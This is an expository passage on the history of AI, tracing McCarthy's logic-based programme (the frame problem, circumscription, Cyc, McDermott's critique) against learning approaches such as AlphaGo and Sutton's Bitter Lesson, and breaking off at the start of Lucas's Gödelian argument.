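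Bar-Hillel also doubted that the conclusion followed. The man might do better to take a taxi or cancel his flight, and the right choice depends on the time, the distance and the speed of the car. McCarthy answered that the logic was meant to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises. This is a fair defence of the deduction, but in making it McCarthy conceded that the premises leave out most of what a sensible person would consider. He accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but thought that the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties and that researchers who solved them there could easily add the complexity. Bar-Hillel thought the argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex to be sound.

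Bar-Hillel's most important question was how a machine with "countless millions of facts" would pick out the relevant ones. McCarthy replied by discussing which facts should be in memory at all. He had left out the fact that one can drive from the home to the airport, because a county with *n* places would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such sentences. For a hundred places this is 4,950 sentences, which nobody remembers in full. A general rule and a hundred locations can replace them. This shows why general rules are useful, but not how to search through them. Almost forty years later, McCarthy admitted that neither he nor anyone else had been able to get a start on using sentences to guide a program's search, as he had advertised in 1958, so Bar-Hillel was right that the difficulty lay in picking out the relevant facts.

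### The frame problem

He was also right that the example ignores time. Its premises have no dates, so after the man has walked to his car, the program still has the premise that he is at his desk. McCarthy later dealt with this in the situation calculus, which he dated to 1964. In this system, a fact is true in a particular situation, which is a snapshot of part of the world, and an action produces a new situation. The man is at his desk in the situation before his walk and at his car in the one after it.

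But now the program can't infer that the car is still at home after the walk, because the sentence about the car's location describes only the earlier situation. The frame problem is how to avoid having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

A small example shows how many statements this takes. A man called Fred is alive, and there is an unloaded gun. Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots Fred. There are three actions and two facts to keep track of:

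| Action | Is Fred alive? | Is the gun loaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Load | No change | Becomes true |
| Wait | No change | No change |
| Shoot a loaded gun | Becomes false | Becomes false |

Three of the six entries are changes, and people would naturally think of stating those. The other three need statements as well, which researchers call frame axioms. One of them says that the gun is loaded after the wait if and only if it was loaded before. In general, with *A* actions, *F* facts and *E* effects, the number of frame axioms is

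$$A\times F-E$$

The number of sentences needed grows quickly with the number of actions and facts. Suppose a household robot has 100 actions and keeps track of 1,000 facts, and each action changes five of them. Its designers would need 500 sentences to say what changes and 99,500 to say what doesn't. If they then taught it to open a window, they would need another 995 to say what this doesn't do, such as move the sofa or cook the dinner.

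It is much better to have a single rule that facts stay the same unless something affects them. McCarthy's *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a version by Vladimir Lifschitz:

$$\neg\,\text{affects}(a,f,s)\rightarrow\big(\text{holds}(f,\text{result}(a,s))\leftrightarrow\text{holds}(f,s)\big)$$

If action *a* does not affect fact *f* in situation *s*, then *f* holds after the action exactly when it held before. This one rule can replace all 99,500 sentences. But to use it, the program must conclude that waiting does not affect the gun, which nobody has stated. It has to infer this from the absence of any statement that waiting does affect the gun, and ordinary logic doesn't permit that inference.

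Similar difficulties arise with the conditions and side effects of actions. The qualification problem is how to avoid listing everything an action requires. For example, passengers must wear clothes to board a plane, but travel agents don't mention this. The ramification problem is how to account for an action's side effects, such as the movement of everything in the car when the man drives away.

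### Birds, penguins and circumscription

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that new premises never cancel an old conclusion. Everyday reasoning isn't monotonic. If you know that a friend has a car, you may conclude that you can ask her for a lift. If you then learn that the car is being repaired, you drop the conclusion, even though she still has a car.

Default reasoning means drawing a conclusion that normally holds while remaining ready to withdraw it. The standard example is that birds fly but penguins don't. "All birds fly" is false, and "all birds fly except penguins" is false too, because of ostriches and birds with clipped wings. Nobody can finish the list. McCarthy's solution was circumscription, a rule for assuming that there are no more exceptions than the known facts require. In the example from his 2004 talk, the program has five sentences:

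1. Things don't fly, unless they are abnormal in way 1.
2. Birds are abnormal in way 1.
3. Birds fly, unless they are abnormal in way 2.
4. Penguins are abnormal in way 2.
5. Penguins don't fly, unless they are abnormal in way 3.

Circumscription makes as few things abnormal as these sentences allow. A camel isn't a bird, so nothing makes it abnormal in way 1, and by the first sentence it doesn't fly. A sparrow is a bird, so it is abnormal in way 1 and the first sentence doesn't apply to it. Nothing makes it abnormal in way 2, so by the third sentence it flies. A penguin is abnormal in way 2, which removes the reason to think it flies, and by the fifth sentence it doesn't. So the things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't penguins.

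This is wrong about ostriches, but easy to correct. You add one sentence saying that ostriches are abnormal in way 2, and another saying that they don't fly unless they are abnormal in a fourth way. The program then withdraws its conclusion that ostriches fly, without any change to the original five sentences.

Formally, let *E* be all the sentences together, *P* the property of being abnormal, and *Z* the property of flying, which may change as the program reduces the exceptions. Circumscription replaces *E* with

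$$E(P,Z)\land\forall P'\,\forall Z'\,\big(E(P',Z')\rightarrow\neg(P'<P)\big)$$

The first part means that the sentences are true. The rest means that they couldn't all be true if only some of the present abnormal cases were abnormal, even if we changed which things fly. Here *P*′ < *P* means that every case abnormal under *P*′ is also abnormal under *P*, but not the other way round.

Applying the same method to the frame problem, by treating every change as an abnormality and assuming as few changes as possible, can give the wrong answer. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who had helped to create this branch of logic, invented the story of Fred and the gun to show this. We expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait, and Fred to die. But the sentences also fit a story in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Fred's death is an exception to the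 rule that things stay as they are, but so is the gun's unloading during the wait, and each happens in only one of the stories. Neither story's set of exceptions therefore contains the other's, so circumscription allows both stories.

The difficulty is that an ordinary "if" doesn't show which event explains which. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, discusses a similar case with three blocks on a table. The first action puts block A on block B. The second would put B on block C, but it fails if A is on B. In logic, "if the first action succeeds, the second fails" means the same as "if the second succeeds, the first fails". People take the first action's success as the reason the second fails, and would find it bizarre to suppose that the first failed for no reason so that the second could succeed.

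Lifschitz solved the shooting problem by making causes explicit. In his axioms, loading causes the gun to be loaded, and shooting causes it to be unloaded and Fred to be dead. The program treats these as the only causes. Since waiting causes nothing, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies.

McCarthy warned that it remained to be seen whether people could write a large body of common sense in this way "without getting other unpleasant surprises". He had hoped that one simple scheme of abnormalities would cover every case, but later reported that it had not worked when he tried it. By 2004 he considered the frame, qualification and ramification problems "significantly solved" within the situation calculus, but not for simultaneous or continuous actions. Meanwhile, many engineers had turned to numerical probabilities to deal with exceptions. By the end of the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia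 of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), this approach was clearly better than non-monotonic logic for many applications.

So the frame problem did not make formalising reasoning impossible, since one rule can replace thousands of sentences. But researchers took years to get a few facts about a gun right, and they still had to formalise everything else that people know.

### Symbols, expert systems and Cyc

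Reasoning could also be formalised without logic. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which states that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that stores structures made of symbols and has processes for creating, copying, changing and destroying them. A computer with a list of chess moves in its memory is an example, and Newell and Simon thought a person was another.

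Newell and Simon's claim that a symbol system is sufficient for general intelligence is a version of the possibility claim, since a computer can be a symbol system. Their claim that one is also necessary means that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a symbol system. They presented this as a hypothesis for experiments to test, and much of their own evidence came from studying how people solve puzzles. McCarthy thought that their early work underestimated the task. Their General Problem Solver treated solving a problem as turning one expression into another by permitted steps, as in algebra, and someone first had to put the problem into that form.

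Even if the hypothesis is true, engineers may not need to understand intelligence to build it. If humans are symbol systems, evolution produced them without understanding anything, and a training program might do the same.

Programs that used rules based on experts' knowledge had some success from the 1970s. Mycin, which advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood, did better in tests than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. McCarthy used it to show that such programs lacked common sense, which the doctor had to supply for Mycin to be safe. Mycin had information about bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but none about doctors, hospitals or death. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would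 probably have died of fluid loss long before the two weeks were up.

One way to fix this is to write the common sense down as well. Douglas Lenat began the largest attempt, Cyc, in 1984. Its staff entered by hand facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people stay dead after they die. Over decades, the project took more than a thousand person-years of work, and the database grew to more than 20 million statements. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Companies and government agencies found uses for it, but it never came close to human-level common sense. In 2007, McCarthy described its contents as "large but spotty".

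Cyc's result is strong evidence against the idea that people can build human-level intelligence by writing down enough facts. It is weaker evidence against McCarthy's view. He thought in 2004 that more statements of the same kind would not be enough, and wanted better ways of representing knowledge first. But if the failure of a huge attempt at formalisation shows only that the right concepts were missing, it is hard to see what failure could count against the programme.

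### McDermott's change of mind

The best-known attack on logical AI is McDermott's *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He set out the reasoning behind the programme, which he had once accepted. On this view, intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge, which they must represent somehow, and people can and should write it down before they write the programs. Since a program must also draw conclusions from what it knows, it is natural to write the knowledge in logic and have the program reason by deduction. McDermott had come to believe that this approach fails because little of human reasoning is deduction.

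A deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. But if you see an empty soda cup and infer that somebody drank the soda, you could be wrong, because somebody may have poured it away. McDermott also argued that people don't prove that their plans will work. Another of his examples was deciding whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) list some of what a program would need to know to decide this: how wire bends, how it fits through holes, how keys slip past tight spots, and the usual sizes and shapes of keys. Even if someone wrote all this down in logic, the program would have to find the few useful inferences among countless pointless ones.

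Logicians might add a second set of sentences that explain how to use the first. McDermott answered that there was nothing general to say about such sentences, and that if people had to design them separately for each kind of problem, they "might as well admit that we are programming after all".

McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) responds point by point to an early version of McDermott's critique. McCarthy agreed that the inference about the soda cup involves something besides deduction, but said that deduction was also essential to it. He defended the idea that planning resembles proof. Someone planning a journey from a timetable can more or less prove, within the simple world of the timetable, that they will arrive by noon, but deciding whether to trust the timetable takes another kind of reasoning. McCarthy also reported that his group had already produced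 two new systems that handled the story of Fred and the gun correctly.

This reply makes deduction only a part of thinking, which is a substantial retreat from the Advice Taker, where deduction led all the way to an action. McCarthy's main defence was that nobody had anything better than logic, which he called "the only game in town". He wrote that the only real way to beat its supporters was to find a much better method that was not "just logic in disguise", and he bet that anyone who tried to devise another language for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic. This was a fair challenge to his opponents in 1986.

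Other researchers thought that McDermott hadn't gone far enough. Bobrow and Stefik argued that logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound but does not help anyone find it. They also rejected the advice to write down the knowledge first. In their experience, experts leave out much of what they know because it seems obvious, and they notice the gaps only when they watch a program do something stupid.

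Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, considers contradictions a more basic problem. Suppose one good engineering model implies that a nuclear power plant will be safe next July, and another implies that it won't. Deduction works within each model but can't settle which to believe, so people decide by debate and negotiation. People manage perfectly well with some conflicting beliefs, but contradictions are especially awkward for a machine that relies on ordinary logic. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so, as Birnbaum (1991) points out in *Rigor mortis*, a single mistake that makes the machine's beliefs inconsistent would allow it to deduce anything.

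Doyle (1987), who had worked with McDermott on non-monotonic logic, largely agrees with him about deduction but not about programming. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, he argues that reasoning is something an agent does, so it depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. One agent could be brilliant and another with the same beliefs useless, because the first draws inferences that matter to its goals while the second draws endless trivial ones. He concludes that people should still formalise a machine's beliefs before they program it, and should formalise its preferences and plans too.

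These critics make a convincing case that deduction is too small a part of reasoning to be its foundation. But most of them still wanted a theory. Bobrow and Stefik wanted a principled account of how knowledge guides a search, and Doyle wanted better mathematical concepts for describing minds. Their objections count against the claim that people must write reasoning down in logic, but they do little to show that people can build intelligence without understanding it.

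### What McCarthy conceded

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCarthy held that nobody could make a machine reason about a subject without first having a logical account of that reasoning. This would rule out any machine that learned to reason without such an account. His own statements were often weaker. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1988) calls the logical approach only "one path" to human-level AI.

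He also thought it clear that humans don't use logic as their basic internal representation, and so accepted that something else might work better for machines. He thought logic was more about how people ought to think than how they do. He saw this as an advantage, because people usually accept correction when someone points out a logical mistake.

McCarthy admitted in 2007 that computers had only limited ways to represent three-dimensional objects, and that these were worse than whatever people use. When you see someone's face, for example, you also have a rough idea of the back of their head, and you would be surprised if it stuck out two feet. He had no good formalism for this sort of partial knowledge. In his 2004 talk, he asked what newborn babies have built into them that nobody had managed to build into a program.

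He made a similar admission about learning. Since the 1940s, people had proposed building a "child machine" that would learn from experience and reading, and he said someone would eventually make it work. He thought the programs of 2007 were far from this because they could represent too little of what a child learns and understood language too poorly to learn much from books. These limits kept the machines of the time from learning common sense, but a better learning method could remove them.

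McCarthy thought that the biological route, which included neural networks, should also succeed eventually. He described the two routes as being in a race in which both runners seemed to be walking. He expected supporters of the biological route to meet many of the problems he had met, since any machine at human level must cope with exceptions, incomplete information and the effects of its actions, whether or not it uses logic. But he did not insist that they would have to solve those problems in theory, and in 2004 he said that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding".

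This concession gives up the claim that building intelligence strictly requires understanding it. It leaves only a prediction that understanding is the more promising route and a preference for that route. McCarthy wrote that it would be much more scientifically satisfying to understand intelligence logically than to get an "intelligent but incomprehensible result" from a computerised form of evolution. He thought the logical approach would be worth pursuing even if the evolutionary approach, which he called "intellectually lazy", won.

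## The view that intelligence can be learned without being understood first

Turing had proposed a route of this kind in 1950. He thought a program that could pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

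Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He hoped there was so little mechanism that people could easily program something similar. He didn't expect them to get it right at the first attempt, so they would have to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He likened this to evolution, but expected it to be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

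Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference, so his idea doesn't exclude McCarthy's. But Turing accepted that the teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside the machine. He argued that a machine with fixed rules for learning can still change the rules it learns, because those are only temporary.

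By 1959 Samuel's checkers program could learn to play better than Samuel himself, although he had chosen the features of a position that it weighed. At about the same time the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a neural network that learned to sort simple images by changing its weights after mistakes. It had only one layer of adjustable weights, which severely limited what it could learn. A single unit of this kind adds up its weighted inputs and gives a signal if the total passes a threshold, so it can't learn to signal when exactly one of two lamps is on. If each lamp alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it even higher. Networks with several layers can learn this, and by the 1980s researchers had an efficient way to train them.

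### How training produces an ability nobody wrote down

Suppose a program has to predict how many minutes a bicycle trip across a city will take. It multiplies the distance in kilometres by one weight and the number of traffic lights by another, and adds the results. The weights start at 3 and 1, which are arbitrary. Training then goes like this:

1. The program makes a guess. The first trip in the records was 2 kilometres long with 3 lights, so the guess is 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 9 minutes.
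2. It compares the guess with the record. The trip took 12 minutes, so the guess was 3 minutes too low.
3. It adjusts each weight by the error, times that weight's input, times a small number called the learning rate, here 0.05. The distance weight becomes 3 + 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 3.3, and the weight for lights becomes 1 + 0.05 × 3 × 3 = 1.45.
4. It repeats this with the next trip, and goes through the records many times.

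With the new weights, the guess for the first trip would be 10.95 minutes, so the error has shrunk from 3 minutes to about 1. In symbols, the adjustment is

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,(y-\hat{y})\,x_i$$

where *η* is the learning rate, *y* the right answer, *ŷ* the guess and *x*ᵢ the input that the weight multiplies. The input matters because it determines how much the weight affects the guess. Raising the weight for lights by 0.1 adds 0.3 minutes to a trip with three lights and nothing to a trip with none. The learning rate is small so that one odd trip, perhaps with a puncture, doesn't undo what came from the others. After thousands of trips, the weight for lights might settle near 1.5. The program then allows a minute and a half for each light, although nobody told it to.

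Somebody still had to decide that distance and traffic lights were worth recording. In a network with many layers, the early units' signals are the later units' inputs, so training also shapes the features that the later units use. The training program works backwards from the error, multiplying effects along the connections to calculate how much each weight contributed. For example, if an early unit's signal enters a later unit with a weight of 3, raising the signal by 0.1 raises the later total by 0.3. This method, backpropagation, largely removes the restriction that McCarthy noticed in Samuel's program, which could use only ready-made features.

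A model that predicts text gives a probability to every word that could come next. After "She put the kettle on to make some", it might give "coffee" a probability of 0.5 and "tea" 0.2. If the next word is "tea", the usual measure of error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The error would be zero if the model had been certain of "tea". Training then adjusts the model to make "tea" more probable and "coffee" less so. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains the right answer. But predicting many different texts well takes more than grammar. For example, being able to divide helps in predicting the end of "Five friends split a bill of 40 dollars, so each of them paid".

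With reward, nobody supplies the right answer at all. The machine tries something and gets a score. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a program that used both kinds of learning. The program, AlphaGo, came from the AI company DeepMind. To imitate human experts, its network changed its weights to make the expert's move more probable, just as a language model does with the next word. To learn from reward, it played whole games and changed its weights according to

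$$\Delta\rho\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial\rho}\,z_t$$

Here *p* is the probability that a network with weights *ρ* gives to the move *a*ₜ it made in position *s*ₜ, and *z*ₜ is +1 if it went on to win and −1 if it lost. Every move the network made becomes slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss. Good moves in a lost game therefore become less likely too, but good moves turn up more often in wins, so over many games they become more likely.

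### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that the history of AI favours learning of this kind. He describes a pattern that has repeated for seventy years. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which is satisfying and always helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a breakthrough comes from a method that uses far more computation for search or learning.

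His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, computing power hardly seems to change, so adding knowledge to a program looks like one of the only ways to improve it. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years. A program that gets better with more computation will improve a great deal in that time, even if nobody has learned anything new about the task.

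Besides chess and Go, Sutton's examples are speech recognition and vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some researchers gave their programs knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to others who used statistics and much more computation. Early vision researchers wrote programs that searched for edges or simple shapes like cylinders. Neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced these programs.

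McCarthy and Sutton drew opposite lessons from Deep Blue. McCarthy saw its enormous search as a sign of missing understanding. Sutton agrees that people don't play that way, but thinks this was no reason to dismiss the method. They could both be right about chess, since McCarthy wanted to learn about intelligence and Sutton asked which methods work best. Go was a better test of whether machines could do without that understanding, because Deep Blue's approach didn't work there.

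### Chess and Go as test cases

McCarthy wrote in 2007 that Go programs played very badly despite researchers' considerable effort, and that this showed people didn't fully understand how humans play. He thought a player must divide a Go position into parts, analyse each separately, and then analyse how they interact. Chess players do this too, but chess programs treated the position as a whole and compensated with more computation. He called the weakness "scandalous" and expected researchers to overcome it sooner or later.

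A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves instead of 80. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²⁴ in chess. No computer can search either game to the end, so a chess program looks some way ahead and then uses a formula to judge the positions it reaches, for example by counting pieces. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist found a successful formula for it.

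AlphaGo learned how to choose moves and judge positions in Go. DeepMind first trained a network to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions from games played online. It was right 57% of the time, while other groups had reached 44%. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind used the improved network's games to train another network to estimate who would win from any position.

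AlphaGo combined these networks with search. It simulated many possible continuations, at each step following the move with the highest total of

$$Q+u,\qquad u\propto\frac{P}{1+N}$$

where *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, *P* is the probability that the first network gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Taking the constant as 1, a move with a probability of 0.4 starts with a bonus of 0.4, which falls to 0.1 after three tries. Unless the simulations are going well, the search then moves on to something else. In the end AlphaGo played the move that it had tried most often.

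Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that never saw a human game. It started with random weights and played itself. A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so after each round DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The better network made the next search stronger, and so on. The quantity that training made small was

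$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting the winner, where *z* is the result and *v* the prediction. The second term is large when the network's move probabilities **p** differ from the search's probabilities **π**. The last term penalizes large weights *θ*, which helps keep the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

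The resulting programs differed mainly in how much people told them about the game:

| Program | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The rules, human games and some hand-made features | Beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015; a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles |
| AlphaGo Master | The same kinds of information, with a learning method like AlphaGo Zero's | Beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online |
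| AlphaGo Zero | The rules and the symmetries of the board | Beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0, and a larger network beat Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | The rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go | Stronger than the leading programs it was compared with in all three |

AlphaGo Zero needed only three days of training for its 100–0 win. It rediscovered much of what human players know, including capturing races, corner sequences and what a group of stones needs to survive. It also found new corner sequences that it came to prefer. But it was slow to learn ladders, the long chains of forced captures that human beginners meet almost immediately.

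These results refute McCarthy's claim that a program's abilities match its designers' understanding, since nobody programmed knowledge of capturing races into AlphaGo Zero. But his diagnosis of Go may still be correct, because the network may have learned to analyse parts of the board separately and then combine them. Its designers helped by using a network whose early layers process small, overlapping patches of the board and whose later layers combine the results. This is a crude version of the division McCarthy described, although nobody specified which stones belong to the same fight.

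McCarthy also predicted that once people better understood the mechanisms of human play, they could build human-level chess programs that needed far less computation. AlphaZero partly achieved this without that understanding. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. These figures overstate the saving, because AlphaZero's large network does far more arithmetic for each position, and training requires a great deal more computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days of training, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

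McCarthy therefore still had a point about efficiency. People learn Go from far fewer games, by some method that nobody could write down for DeepMind to use. But he was wrong to think that someone would have to discover that method before a machine could play well. Go is a favourable case, though, because its rules let a program try any move and see exactly what happens, and the final score shows clearly who won. Someone trying to calm an angry customer can't test every reply in this way and has no clear score to judge the result by.

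### How much human insight remains

Sutton chose his examples with hindsight, and all of them have a clear measure of success. A fair test would also count the projects in which more computation achieved little, which he doesn't attempt. The best reply is neural networks' success with language since he wrote the essay in 2019. Language had long been a stronghold of methods based on symbols and rules, and in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the breakthrough "totally unanticipated". He could hardly have selected this example in advance. But he doesn't treat the lesson as a law. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in 2025, he called it an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

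In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks argued that without this design, learning would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose and label the training images, which he regarded as another way of building in knowledge. He blamed some of the networks' mistakes on knowledge that people had left out. One network mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light.

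DeepMind's own experiments support Brooks on the importance of design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and changed only the architecture, or how the units are connected. A newer type of layer raised the program's rating by over 600 points, and using one network for both moves and predictions added about another 600. On this scale, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about three games in four. Sutton admits something similar about generalisation, the ability to do well on cases that were not in the training data. He told Patel that nothing in the usual training method makes a network generalise well, and that when networks do, it is because researchers tried different designs until one worked.

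So people still have to choose a good inductive bias, which is a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. But this takes much less understanding than McCarthy wanted. A network designed to treat all parts of a picture alike still has to learn how to recognise a face, and the same idea was useful for Go. The researchers found many of these designs by experiment, as Turing had expected builders of child machines to do.

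People usually have to choose the reward as well. In Go the reward follows from the rules, but a machine learning to give advice needs someone to judge its answers or write a test for them. This puts a good deal of human judgement into the machine. However, judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a teacher can mark a proof that she would never have found herself.

Language models also depend on people for the text they learn from. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that this makes chess and Go poor analogies for them. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to explore, but somebody has to write a text, and its quality depends on that person's reasons for writing it. Training on text from another language model doesn't remove this dependence, because that model also learned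 from people. The essay compares choosing training texts to suit a particular test with the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

Language models depend heavily on what people have written, which weakens them as examples of the bitter lesson. This dependence gives much less support to the claim that people must understand intelligence first. Someone who writes down a recipe or an argument about taxes uses intelligence, usually without knowing how it works. Children also learn most of what they know, including arithmetic, from other people, and their parents don't need a theory of intelligence for this to happen.

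Learning from human examples might still limit what a machine can achieve. AlphaGo Zero's designers tested this by training a similar network only to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the version that learned by playing itself, but that version defeated it within a day of training. But AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master started from human games, improved through self-play, and then beat the best human players. So learning from people first needn't prevent a machine from overtaking them, at least when it can practise afterwards and find out whether it has succeeded.

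### Sutton on language models

Sutton considers large language models a dead end for reaching superintelligence, although many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger ones. He told Patel that they use massive computation, as his essay recommends, but are also a way to put in lots of human knowledge. He expects machines that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he again described them as both an example and a counterexample of the essay's lesson. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he estimated that the skilful use of language makes up 20 or 25 percent of intelligence.

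One of Sutton's complaints is that language models have no goal. He cites McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which requires goals, and says that predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal because it doesn't change the world. Patel answered that developers also train these models with rewards for solving problems, and that the models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because the permitted steps are known in advance, as in a game, whereas a machine has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions. His complaint about goals therefore applies mainly to models that have only learned to predict text.

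Sutton also objects that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. A new employee gradually learns what a particular client likes and how the company really works, which nobody could have put into the training data. A model can use notes about the client if they are included in its input, but Sutton doesn't count this as learning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) suggests that AI companies teach their models in advance to do things like use a web browser because they expect the models to be poor at learning on the job. It also mentions a simpler explanation, that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Learning a job over several months is a cognitive task that nearly everyone can do, so a human-level machine would need to be able to do it too, whether or not its weights change.

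Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this could work in principle. He doesn't object to prior knowledge itself, but says that researchers become attached to it and neglect methods that would eventually do better. AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master fits his view. But Master was much better than any human player, so even if starting from human knowledge is the worse route to superintelligence, it may be good enough to reach human level.

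Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The machine would set itself small problems, like a baby trying to make a toy repeat a sound. It would learn a way of behaving that solves each problem, then learn to predict what usually happens when it behaves that way, and use these predictions to plan. The Tech reports that he has no large-scale demonstration yet, because networks that keep learning tend to lose old abilities or become unable to learn new ones. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to solve this. They want to give each weight its own learning rate, so that a new example makes large changes to only a few weights. They also want to keep adding new units with random weights.

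This programme rests on Sutton's theory that an intelligent machine needs a way of choosing actions, an estimate of how well things are going, a representation of its current situation, and a model of what its actions will lead to. He thinks the core of such a machine might fit into about five pages of code. He rejects attempts to write down what minds contain, but he wants to understand how they learn. If language models reach human level without learning in the way he describes, that will be evidence against his theory as well as McCarthy's.

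## The argument from Gödel's theorem

McCarthy and Sutton disagree about how to build an intelligent machine, but they both think people can build one. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that no machine could be a complete model of a human mind. His argument rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### The theorem

A formal system proves statements from starting statements called axioms. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic is complete. The arithmetic must include both addition and multiplication of whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a theory of addition alone can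 be complete.

For any such system *F*, Gödel showed how to construct a particular sentence *G* that *F* can neither prove nor disprove. The construction has three stages:

1. Turn expressions into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 2. The expression 0 = 0 then becomes 1, 2, 1. You can pack these into one number by using them as powers of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone can recover the expression by factorising 90. A proof is a list of expressions, so it gets a number too.
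2. Turn facts about proofs into facts about numbers. A program can check whether a proof follows the rules. So "*x* is the number of a proof of expression number *y*" is a definite relation between two numbers, much like "*x* is a multiple of *y*", and *F* can settle each case of it.
3. Make a sentence about itself. Take the formula "If you put the number *x* into the blank in formula number *x*, *F* cannot prove the result." It has a blank where *x* stands, and it has a number of its own, say *k*. Put *k* into the blank. The sentence you get is *G*: "If you put *k* into the blank in formula number *k*, *F* cannot prove the result." But the result is *G* itself.

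*F* can then prove

$$G\leftrightarrow\neg\,\text{Prov}_F(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$$

where ⌜*G*⌝ is the number of *G*. In words, *G* is true exactly when *F* does not prove it.

Suppose that *F* proved *G*. The proof can be checked within *F*, so *F* would also prove that *G* is provable. By the formula above, *F* would then prove that *G* is false, and so would be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true exactly when *F* does not prove it.

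This reasoning is exact enough for *F* itself to carry out. *F* therefore proves

$$\text{Con}(F)\rightarrow G$$

where Con(*F*) is the statement that *F* is consistent. If *F* could also prove Con(*F*), it would prove *G*, which a consistent system cannot do. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Another system can always prove *G*, if only by taking it as an axiom, though that system will have an unprovable sentence of its own. So neither theorem shows that there are truths nobody can ever prove.

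### Lucas's argument

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system *F*.
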